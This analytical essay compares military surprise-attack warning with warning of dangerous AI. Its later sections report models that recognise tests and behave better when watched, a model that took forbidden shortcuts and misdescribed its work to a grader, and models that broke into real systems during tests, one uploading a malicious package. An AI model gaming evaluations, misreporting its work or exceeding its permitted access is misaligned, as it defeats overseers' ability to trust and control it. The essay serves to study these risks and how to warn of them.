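The raid also depends on the defender not having thought of it. Suppose the raiders would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, so they need at least an even chance. If the troops are alert on 40 per cent of days, the raid's chance of success falls to 50 per cent, and any further alertness makes it a bad bet. To see the need for alertness, the commander only has to ask how a raid would go if his men were asleep, even if he doesn't believe one is coming. Writing about 7 October in Military Strategy Magazine, Wirtz argues that Israeli officers instead judged the Hamas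 plan by how it would fare against an alert army. Yaakov Amidror, a former Israeli national security adviser, said more bluntly that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

Being alert on 40 per cent of days protects the troops only if the raiders can't tell which days those are. If they can, they will wait for a day when the troops are not alert.

### Thirteen surprise attacks, thirteen successes

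Azar Gat's article for INSS lists 13 wars of the twentieth century that began with an attempt at surprise, and says that the list is complete:

- Japan against Russia (1904) and the United States (1941)
- Germany against the Soviet Union (1941)
- North Korea against South Korea, and China against the United Nations forces there (both 1950)
- Israel against Egypt (1956 and 1967)
- China against India (1962)
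- the Soviet Union against Czechoslovakia (1968)
- Egypt and Syria against Israel (1973)
- Iraq against Iran (1980) and Kuwait (1990)
- Argentina against the British in the Falkland Islands (1982)

In every case, Gat writes, the attacker achieved surprise. Surprises attempted in the middle of a war have a mixed record.

The obvious objection is that the list is a selected sample. Attackers strike when they expect the victim to be unready, and an attack that is called off doesn't start a war, so it never reaches the list. Suppose a country's neighbour considers attacking it in ten crises and goes ahead only when it sees that the defences are down. If the country is unready in eight of the crises, it suffers eight attacks, all surprises. If it improves and is unready in only two, it suffers two attacks, again all surprises. The attacker's success rate is 100 per cent in both cases, even though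 the number of surprises has fallen by three-quarters.

Gat gives two answers to this objection. He argues that historians know the wars of the twentieth century so well that they could hardly have missed a failed surprise attack. He also finds it "mind-boggling" that every decision to go ahead succeeded, even if attackers can wait for a good moment.

His first answer deals with attacks that failed, but the difficulty is with attacks that never took place, which leave far less evidence. His second answer is fair, because real attackers see the defences imperfectly and should sometimes misjudge them. But there are only 13 cases, and if such attacks succeeded nine times in ten, all 13 would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

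The count also depends on which attacks qualify. On 3 December 1971 Pakistan opened its full-scale war with India by bombing Indian airfields. The bombing did little damage because India had expected such a strike and sheltered its aircraft. Gat could reply that the war had already begun, since Indian troops were fighting in East Pakistan. The 1973 attack on Israel counts as a success, although Israel had started mobilising hours before it.

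Avner Barnea's reply, which INSS published in March 2025 together with Gat's response, offers three counterexamples: Israel's reported forecast of the Shah's fall, the American and British warnings to Ukraine, and the Shin Bet's warning in the 1980s of a Jewish underground's plan to destroy the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. These are weak against Gat's claim as he framed it, because the Shah's fall and the al-Aqsa plot were not attacks that open a war, and Gat had already called Ukraine an exception in the present century.

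Barnea is more persuasive about what to do. He recommends that analysts plot each threat's probability against the harm that would follow if they misjudged it, which is a rougher version of the threshold formula. He argues that on the night before 7 October, officers considered the probability of an attack but neglected the harm.

He also blames Israel for never reforming its intelligence services thoroughly, and contrasts it with the United States, which he says reforms all the time. Amy Zegart's count of neglected American reforms before 11 September weakens that comparison. Gat responds that no reform in any country affected the result in his 13 cases. But his list could not have revealed a reform that worked by persuading an enemy not to attack.

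Gat also infers that closed minds and groupthink cannot explain the outcome, since it never varied. But a list of cases in which surprise always succeeded can't test any explanation, including his own. Ariel Levite made this complaint about the study of warning in general, and compared Pearl Harbor with Midway so that he could set a successful warning beside a failed one. The comparison is imperfect because Midway took place during a war. People have the same biases in war as in peace, yet by Gat's account surprise succeeds less reliably once a war has begun, when troops are already mobilised and leaders expect to be attacked. This is some evidence that readiness can make surprise rarer even if human nature stays the same.

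Gat does not consider surprise almost inevitable, though many people draw that conclusion from his list. His reason is that warning is not "a binary question of all or nothing".

### Whether forecasts can improve

Some evidence suggests that intelligence analysts can forecast well and that training helps, so surprises can probably be made rarer. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 numerical forecasts that one government's intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Analysts put 94 per cent of them on the correct side of even odds. The forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in what happened, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

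The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. Events they called 75 per cent likely, for example, tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and Barnes extended the research to 3,622 forecasts in the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and found no support for the suspicion that the analysts had simply been answering easy questions.

However, good forecasting in general does not guarantee good warning, because an analyst can score well on 1,500 ordinary questions and still miss the only war. The 2014 figures imply that the events in question happened in either about 40 or about 60 per cent of cases, whereas a surprise attack might come once in decades.

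Mandel and Barnes's proposed correction shows how the two aims can conflict. They found that the forecasts became more accurate overall if readers made them more extreme, treating 75 per cent as 90 per cent and 10 per cent as zero. One forecast in their sample gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. The correction would reduce this to zero, although a 10 per cent chance of war is ample reason to take a cheap precaution.

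Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that training can improve predictions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), an article with almost the same title as Richards Heuer's book, reports on a contest in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Training in probability improved their forecasts, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Some participants were consistently better than others, and they tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. The participants were cleverer and better informed than the general population, but intelligence analysts presumably are too, so the results may apply to them.

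AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won the contest before.

Every question in a forecasting contest names an event and a closing date, so the forecasters cannot overlook the possibility. Officials can overlook a possibility even after thinking of it, as American commanders did when they considered a raid on Hawaii before December 1941 and set the idea aside. Contests also rarely involve an enemy who is hiding the answer. Kuran's model suggests that the timing of a mass revolt can depend on facts that no forecaster has, so for some events forecasting scores may stop improving well short of perfection.

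### Whether AI will end surprise

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks AI will improve short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate surprise. He made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2025), which stresses the shortage of reliable data, and again in a shorter article, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

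Some of his reasons concern evidence. An AI system cannot analyse what nobody has collected about a closed country such as North Korea, and secrecy rules may keep it from seeing material its own government holds. Adversaries will use AI to produce false evidence in bulk. A system that learns from history may also rely too much on precedent, as American analysts did over Cuba in 1962.

Human analysts have these problems too, and the analysts of 1962 made that mistake without a computer. Whether AI makes surprise rarer depends on how it compares with people working from the same incomplete files, but Brenner mostly compares it with a perfect forecaster.

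He also argues that the future is not settled. Meteorologists will never forecast distant weather exactly, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow over time. Politics is even harder to forecast because governments, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. This limits long-range prediction, but it matters less once an enemy has decided what to do. By the first days of October 1973, Egypt and Syria had decided to attack, and Israel's difficulty was discovering a plan that already existed.

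Brenner's best argument is that a machine cannot make people reconsider when they are unwilling to, and Zeira is one of his examples. He doubts that more capable AI would help, because a system able to argue for its own view could resist correction as much as Zeira did and be more persuasive. He adds that if all of a government's systems did agree, surprise would become more likely. That is plausible where the systems share data or training, because their agreement would then add little independent evidence, as when two reports rely on the same intercepts.

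Brenner gives good reasons to think that some surprises will still happen despite AI, but none to think that their number will stay the same. Several of the failures in 1973 and 2023 were failures to remember and keep track of information, tasks at which he concedes AI excels. Analysts in 1973 never added up the reports they explained away, and some officers who read the detailed version of Jericho Wall had not heard of the earlier outline. If secrecy rules had allowed an AI system access to both documents, it could have put them side by side, though an officer would still have had to read the result.

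### Defences that work without warning

Roberta Wohlstetter ended *Pearl Harbor* by accepting that no codebreaking or other magic would provide certainty. "Our plans must work without it," she wrote. Handel, after writing about the inevitability of surprise, similarly advised armies to base their plans, deployments and mobilisation on the assumption that they would have no warning time.

Both of them thought warning had some use, and even an incomplete warning helped Israel on the Golan Heights in 1973. Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely, but it had also reported the growing number of Syrian tanks. In response, the army sent the 7th Armoured Brigade, which raised Israeli strength there from 77 tanks to 177 and cut Syria's advantage in tanks from 11 to 1 to a little under 5 to 1. The army reinforced the Golan rather than Sinai because Israeli towns and villages lay close behind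 the Golan, with no desert in between to absorb an advance.

Gat believes that the Golan would have fallen without those tanks, Marwan's last-minute warning and the mobilisation that followed. Nobody can prove this, but it is reasonable given the odds. The analysts' forecast was wrong, but their count of the enemy's tanks was still valuable because a commander could act on it without agreeing with them about Syria's intentions.

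Gat therefore argues that although a country can't keep its forces fully mobilised, it should always have enough in place to prevent a collapse if the enemy attacks with no notice. In his view Israel was far below that minimum in 2023, on the Lebanese border as well as around Gaza, because the army counted on precise warning of a Hezbollah raid.

Barnea objects that this would require a much larger standing army, at the expense of the economy. Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had chosen a small regular force and a large reserve for that reason. This depended on intelligence giving enough warning to call up the reserve. Gat answers that he wants a minimum, not a permanent high alert, but he doesn't say how large the minimum should be.

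The value of a permanent garrison depends on how often warning fails. Suppose a surprise attack would do 100 units of damage, the chance of an attack is 5 per cent a year, and a garrison would halve the damage whenever no warning came. If warning fails four times in ten, the garrison prevents an average of one unit of damage a year. If it fails once in ten, the garrison prevents a quarter of a unit. A government that overrates its intelligence service will therefore keep too small a garrison, and won't discover the mistake until the service fails.

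Permanent defences can also rest on a mistaken forecast. Israel's barrier around Gaza was in place regardless of warning, but Southern Command had prepared for fighters to cross at six to eight points, and Hamas broke through at about 30. Handel recommended frequent exercises under conditions of surprise. An exercise in which the attackers chose the number of crossings and the garrison had no notice would have been an inexpensive way to test the defence against more than eight.

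## How the approach of dangerous AI differs from a surprise attack

Some researchers expect AI systems to become capable of grave harm, either through misuse or by acting against their operators' wishes. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. He was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. He expects the main disputes about the danger to remain open until it is too late to change course.

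Governments developed warning intelligence to watch enemy armies. Dangerous AI differs from an attack in ways that sometimes make warning easier and sometimes harder.

| Difference from an attack | How it helps warning | How it hinders warning |
|---|---|---|
| There may be no enemy, plan or date | Nobody is waiting for the defender to be unready | Spies have no attack order to find |
| There are no past cases | It doesn't | Nobody can calculate a base rate |
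| Companies hold the best evidence | Governments can ask for it or require it by law | Companies have reasons both to publicise and to withhold it |
| Testers can examine the system itself | They can measure some abilities before release | They can miss others |
| The system may recognise a test | Testers can vary the test and repeat it | Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence |
| The danger may grow by degrees | There may be more time to respond | No single event forces a decision |
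| The response may have to come before any harm | It doesn't | Leaders must pay to prevent something that has never happened |

### No plan to steal and no cases to count

By December 1941 Japanese officers had decided to attack Pearl Harbor, so a spy could in principle have learned the target and date. An AI developer, by contrast, usually wants to build a useful product and may not know what a new model can do until it has trained it. The date on which AI becomes dangerous is therefore closer to a mystery than to a secret. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), points out that a technology can disrupt a country without anyone intending it. This lack of intent gives the defender one advantage, because a company that finds a danger in its own product often has reasons to fix it, whereas an attacker has no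 reason to make an attack less harmful.

The lack of past cases is a more serious handicap. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale Irving fears, but that would be true whether the risk was small or was large and still growing. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters in this field have no settled predictions to check their accuracy against.

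Surveys of experts are a poor substitute for a base rate. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year. In an earlier survey, some researchers forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 44 years. Others answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their forecast was 121 years.

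How much this uncertainty matters depends on the precaution. Suppose one official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent and another at 1 per cent. If a precaution would avert a loss 1,000 times its cost, the threshold formula justifies it when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.1 per cent, so both officials should support it. If it would avert a loss 20 times its cost, the threshold is nearly 5 per cent, and only the first official should support it. Disagreement about the probability is therefore a weak reason to skip safety tests but a serious obstacle to the general pause that Irving wants.

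### Evidence in the companies' hands

An army preparing a surprise attack hides its strength, but an AI company advertises what its models can do. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the American developer Anthropic, announced the company's most capable general release so far and warned that, without safeguards, people could use it to cause serious damage. Both statements may be true, and both make the product sound powerful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists achievements from testing, including solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes.

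Some critics distrust the warnings about AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. But Jacob Coxon, in a public warning quoted in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* (Angus, 2026), says that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more freely in private.

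Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in AI ability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. The leading companies are best placed to measure this, but they may be reluctant to share the figures because of competitors, regulators and their own reputations.

A company's statement is better evidence when it goes against the company's commercial interest. An admission that a model might act against its makers' wishes is therefore more informative than a claim of great ability, which attracts customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk posed by such behaviour from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic was still assessing its own product. Governments can also pass a law requiring companies to hand over their records, whereas Israel in 1973 could not require Egypt to hand over its war plans.

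### Testing ability directly

AI testers can examine a system directly by giving it tasks, whereas American analysts in 1950 had to judge China's military strength from a distance. Anthropic judged from its tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

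Tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

Standard tests can also mislead because they do not capture the complexity of the real world, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants. Sarma and colleagues add that models often reach the top of a leading test within two years, after which the test cannot measure further improvement. Test questions have also appeared in some models' training data, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

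### When a system recognises a test

The nearest counterpart to enemy deception is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Suppose a dangerous model fails a safety test 90 per cent of the time when it does not recognise the test, and a safe model fails 10 per cent of the time. If the dangerous model recognises the test, it behaves just like the safe one. The testers initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and then it passes.

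| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that the model is dangerous, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 3% |
| Half the time | 50% | 12% |
| Always | 90% | 20% |

If a dangerous model always recognises a test and behaves safely during it, testers learn nothing from a pass, whatever the model's reason for behaving differently. A driver who slows down on seeing a police car may have no plan to deceive the police. Similarly, a model may have learned in training that caution is rewarded in situations that look like tests. Recognising a test therefore does not prove that a model intends to deceive, although a model with that intent would need to be able to recognise tests.

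Developers now report how often their models recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model showed signs of recognising a test in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. The measure is meant to count only cases in which the recognition also influenced a real choice. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no information about whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot treat the 43 per cent as a rate of deception or use it to work out how far to discount the other results.

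*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task. When the instructions mentioned that the task was measuring its behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The task was artificial, and the paper describes the work as very tentative. The experiment shows that a model can behave much better when it knows somebody is checking, but it doesn't show why.

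In the same work, peralice at first mistook several reports of cheating for errors by the automatic grader, because the model's account of what it had done sounded honest. When peralice looked more closely, it turned out that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Israeli analysts in 1973 were also quick to accept innocent explanations, but peralice could go back and check the model's work line by line.

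Testers have other advantages over an intelligence service facing a human deceiver. They can run a test thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results. But if a model did have a hidden aim, a long record of good behaviour on minor tasks would be little reassurance, as with Axelrod's patient double agent. A model that can recognise tests might also mistake a real computer system for a mock-up, and may then be more reckless with it.

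### Whether slow adoption leaves time to react

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, there may never be an event that settles whether the warnings were right, as an attack does. Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argue that disruption now rarely comes from a single hidden threat and more often builds up from several pressures at once. If officials compare each AI model only with the one before, every step may look acceptable. Analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they reset the odds of war after each report. Officials can avoid this by comparing every model with a threshold set in advance.

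The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument for thinking that gradual change will leave time to react. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits have to change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for example, brought large gains only after factory owners redesigned their factories, which took decades. On this view, people will encounter most problems while AI use is still limited and will be able to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience instead of basing drastic policies on uncertain forecasts.

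This argument is strong for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or dangerous dependence on AI in hospitals and power grids. Adoption also leaves visible evidence, including sales, job advertisements and accident reports. However, adoption can be much faster than the history of electricity suggests. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that electric light took about 70 years after Edison's bulb to reach most American homes, while smartphones and AI language models spread far more quickly.

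The argument is weaker for harms that one user or one company could cause. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank does not have to wait for the bank to adopt it, and an AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society's main defences against misuse, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails, should be outside the model, and that defenders can use AI too. That may work against fraud, but it is less reassuring if the first serious misuse could kill many people.

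The response to those harms has to come before any damage occurs. The warning paradox applies here, because successful safeguards prevent the harm that would have shown they were worth the expense. AI developers can partly avoid this problem by testing the same model with and without its safeguards, whereas an intelligence service cannot rerun a crisis to find out whether the enemy would have attacked an unprepared country.

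### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no unmistakable sign that AGI is approaching, though many people would like to wait for one. AGI is AI that could do most mental work as well as people can.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. He thinks people in such groups worry more about looking foolish than about wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without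 embarrassment.

Yudkowsky thinks no achievement in AI will have this effect, because people can always explain it away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess required less general intelligence than people had thought. Experts can't be relied on to foresee a breakthrough either. In 1901, two years before he helped to achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. One reader of the essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the last one. If breakthroughs arrive like this, "decades away" will sound equally reasonable until the end, so Yudkowsky concludes that people should act without waiting for agreement.

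Katja Grace (2021), who runs surveys of AI researchers, accepts that embarrassment slows people's response to danger but denies that they need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even while a fire alarm rang. Concern usually grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish. For example, scientists were already studying the damage to the ozone layer before an official American report in 1976 helped bring about bans on the chemicals responsible.

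Grace also points out that people build fire alarms deliberately. Somebody decides in advance that a certain amount of smoke will set off the alarm and that everyone must then leave, and can write that rule without looking frightened. This is her best point, because it means governments could create the missing alarm for AI. Lists of military indicators work the same way. An agreed sign of dangerous AI would still need an agreed response, and people would have to practise it, as schoolchildren practise fire drills.

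Events since 2017 have partly supported both of them. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, art and driving as signs that AGI was close, and that AI has since mastered such tasks but people still don't agree. Ball's article shows that the dispute continues. But voicing the fear has become much less embarrassing. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites a public warning about extinction signed by the three most cited living AI scientists. After Coxon's warning in September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him, and Angus reports that American politicians of both parties were calling for action.

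Opinion has therefore shifted much as Grace described, without a single decisive event. Yudkowsky had expected prominent heads of research groups to keep dismissing such fears until very late, which now looks too pessimistic about at least some of them. Opinion may still be moving too slowly, and Grace herself doubted that the usual process was adequate.

### A rival's secret programme and DeepSeek

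If a hostile state builds a powerful AI system in secret, detecting it is almost the same problem as detecting a planned surprise attack. The enemy has plans to hide and can use denial and deception, and foreign analysts cannot test the system. The closest precedent is the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had expected.

Analysts can look for signs of an AI programme, such as purchases of advanced chips, new power supplies and scientists who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. An AI programme may be harder to confirm than a nuclear one, because a finished model is a computer file and releases nothing like the radioactive debris that an American aircraft collected after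 the first Soviet nuclear test.

Governments can easily misjudge a rival even when little is secret, as the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 showed. The Chinese company released the model in January 2025, and it came close to the best American models at reasoning. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Langan Riekhof and Lin say R1 was a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not to most AI researchers, because papers, patents and business activity had already shown China's progress. A month before releasing R1, DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the model underlying it.

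Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise partly on officials who seldom talked to researchers. They also describe a failure of imagination. American export controls had limited China's access to the best chips, so Chinese engineers tailored their software to get more out of the chips they had, an old technique that had gone out of fashion as chips improved. The belief that progress always required better hardware had much the same effect as the Concept in 1973, since it made evidence of Chinese progress easier to discount.

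The claim that specialists were not surprised is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite a discussion among Stanford academics that appeared more than three weeks after R1's release, so hindsight could have influenced the participants. Forecasts from December 2024 would be a better test. The claim also depends on who counts as a specialist, because the paper says that people who studied China professionally had not considered the software route. In Lanir's terms, R1 was probably at most a situational surprise for researchers who followed DeepSeek's papers, since they might have misjudged its date or quality. For policymakers, it was closer to a fundamental surprise.

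A secret programme would be harder to judge because it would publish no papers. Analysts would have to rely more on estimates of its chips, and R1 shows how misleading those could be. If a rival has a tenth of America's computing power but uses it three times as efficiently, it can do almost a third as much as America. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest asking scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints and see what they can achieve. An American team limited to the chips China could obtain might have found the software route before DeepSeek demonstrated it.

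## Warning signs of dangerous AI and how they are being read

By late 2026, outsiders knew much more about the leading American AI developers than they could learn about a secret foreign programme. They had four kinds of evidence, each of which could also be explained in a less alarming way.

| Evidence | What it may indicate | Less alarming explanation | Who holds the data | Action tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
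| Faster progress on tests | AI is speeding up the development of AI | A new training method gave a temporary boost | Developers, especially for unreleased models | None directly, but it can trip a developer's threshold |
| A developer says it has met a threshold | AI is nearing a level that calls for more caution | The developer's forecast is wrong | The developer | The steps in the developer's own policy |
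| Intrusions during tests | Models can break into real systems and may do so recklessly | Testers connected them to the internet by mistake | Developers and the companies they hacked | Little that anyone fixed in advance |
| Experts' public warnings | Well-informed people see a growing danger | Many are reacting to the same report | Partly public, partly inside the companies | None |

### Faster research at Anthropic

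AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, a dangerous ability could appear before testers or governments are ready for it. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this possible speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

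Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

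The main innocent explanation for the acceleration is a new technique. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The next year of scores should help show which explanation is right, because the boost from one technique should fade, while a speed-up caused by AI should last or grow as the models improve.

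Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will speed up research as much as people expect. Narayanan points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, because people still do the work that is hard to specify. This is a good objection to judging the speedup by how much code AI writes, but a weaker one to METR's estimate, which measures how fast the resulting models improve.

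Those measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, though. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI research depends on the sort of judgement needed to design useful tests, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the scores suggest.

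Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of research speed without a matching increase in computing power suggests that computing power is not yet a tight limit, but it could become one.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models rule that out.

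Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and there is no obvious sign that Anthropic was hiding bad news, since it let METR publish an alarming conclusion. METR could also disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. But readers cannot check how METR interpreted that material, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Ukrainian officials made a similar complaint about the American warnings in 2022.

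An earlier episode shows why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2.

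In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the low risk estimate in Anthropic's previous report but judged the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

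### A threshold met on expectation

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's or government's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a related threshold for the speed of progress, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

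In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Observation could not have settled the question, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two.

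Warning when a developer is expected to reach a threshold, rather than after it has done so, reduces late warnings but adds false alarms. Suppose 100 developers have such a threshold, 40 of them will reach the specified speed within a year, and the safeguards take six months to build. Measurements detect 36 of the 40, but only after they have reached that speed, and give false alarms for 3 of the other 60. Forecasts made six months ahead catch 34 of the 40 and give false alarms for 15 of the other 60.

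| Rule | Warned in time | Warned late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn when observed | 0 | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| Warn when observed or expected | 34 | 5 | 1 | 17 |

The second rule produces 34 timely warnings but also 14 more false alarms. Under the threshold formula, that trade-off is worthwhile if the response is better security or more testing, but harder to justify if the response is to stop training for a year.

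A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check than a test score, so a developer has more freedom to announce it when convenient. Anthropic's announcement was not clearly against its commercial interest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's original filing as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and investors may welcome news that the plan is working. METR's estimate is therefore better evidence than the announcement. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

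### Intrusions during tests

In mid-2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

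OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. Jen Easterly, who ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, writes in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible.

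One reading is that these were badly configured tests. A model told to hack a simulated company, and which believes the company is simulated, is doing what its testers asked. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but it did not include a separate case that British government testers had reported.

The other reading is that the intrusions were early warnings. Anthropic itself judged the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to what the developer intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on despite that evidence.

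Both readings are partly right, because the incidents are stronger evidence of some dangers than of others. Suppose a careful model would ignore signs that a target was real in one test out of five, and a reckless model in four out of five. Ignoring the signs is then four times as likely from a reckless model, which makes it moderate evidence of recklessness. It is hardly any evidence of hostility, because an obedient model that believed it was in a simulation might do the same as a model with a hidden hostile aim. Breaking into a real company is strong evidence of ability, whatever the model believed at the time.

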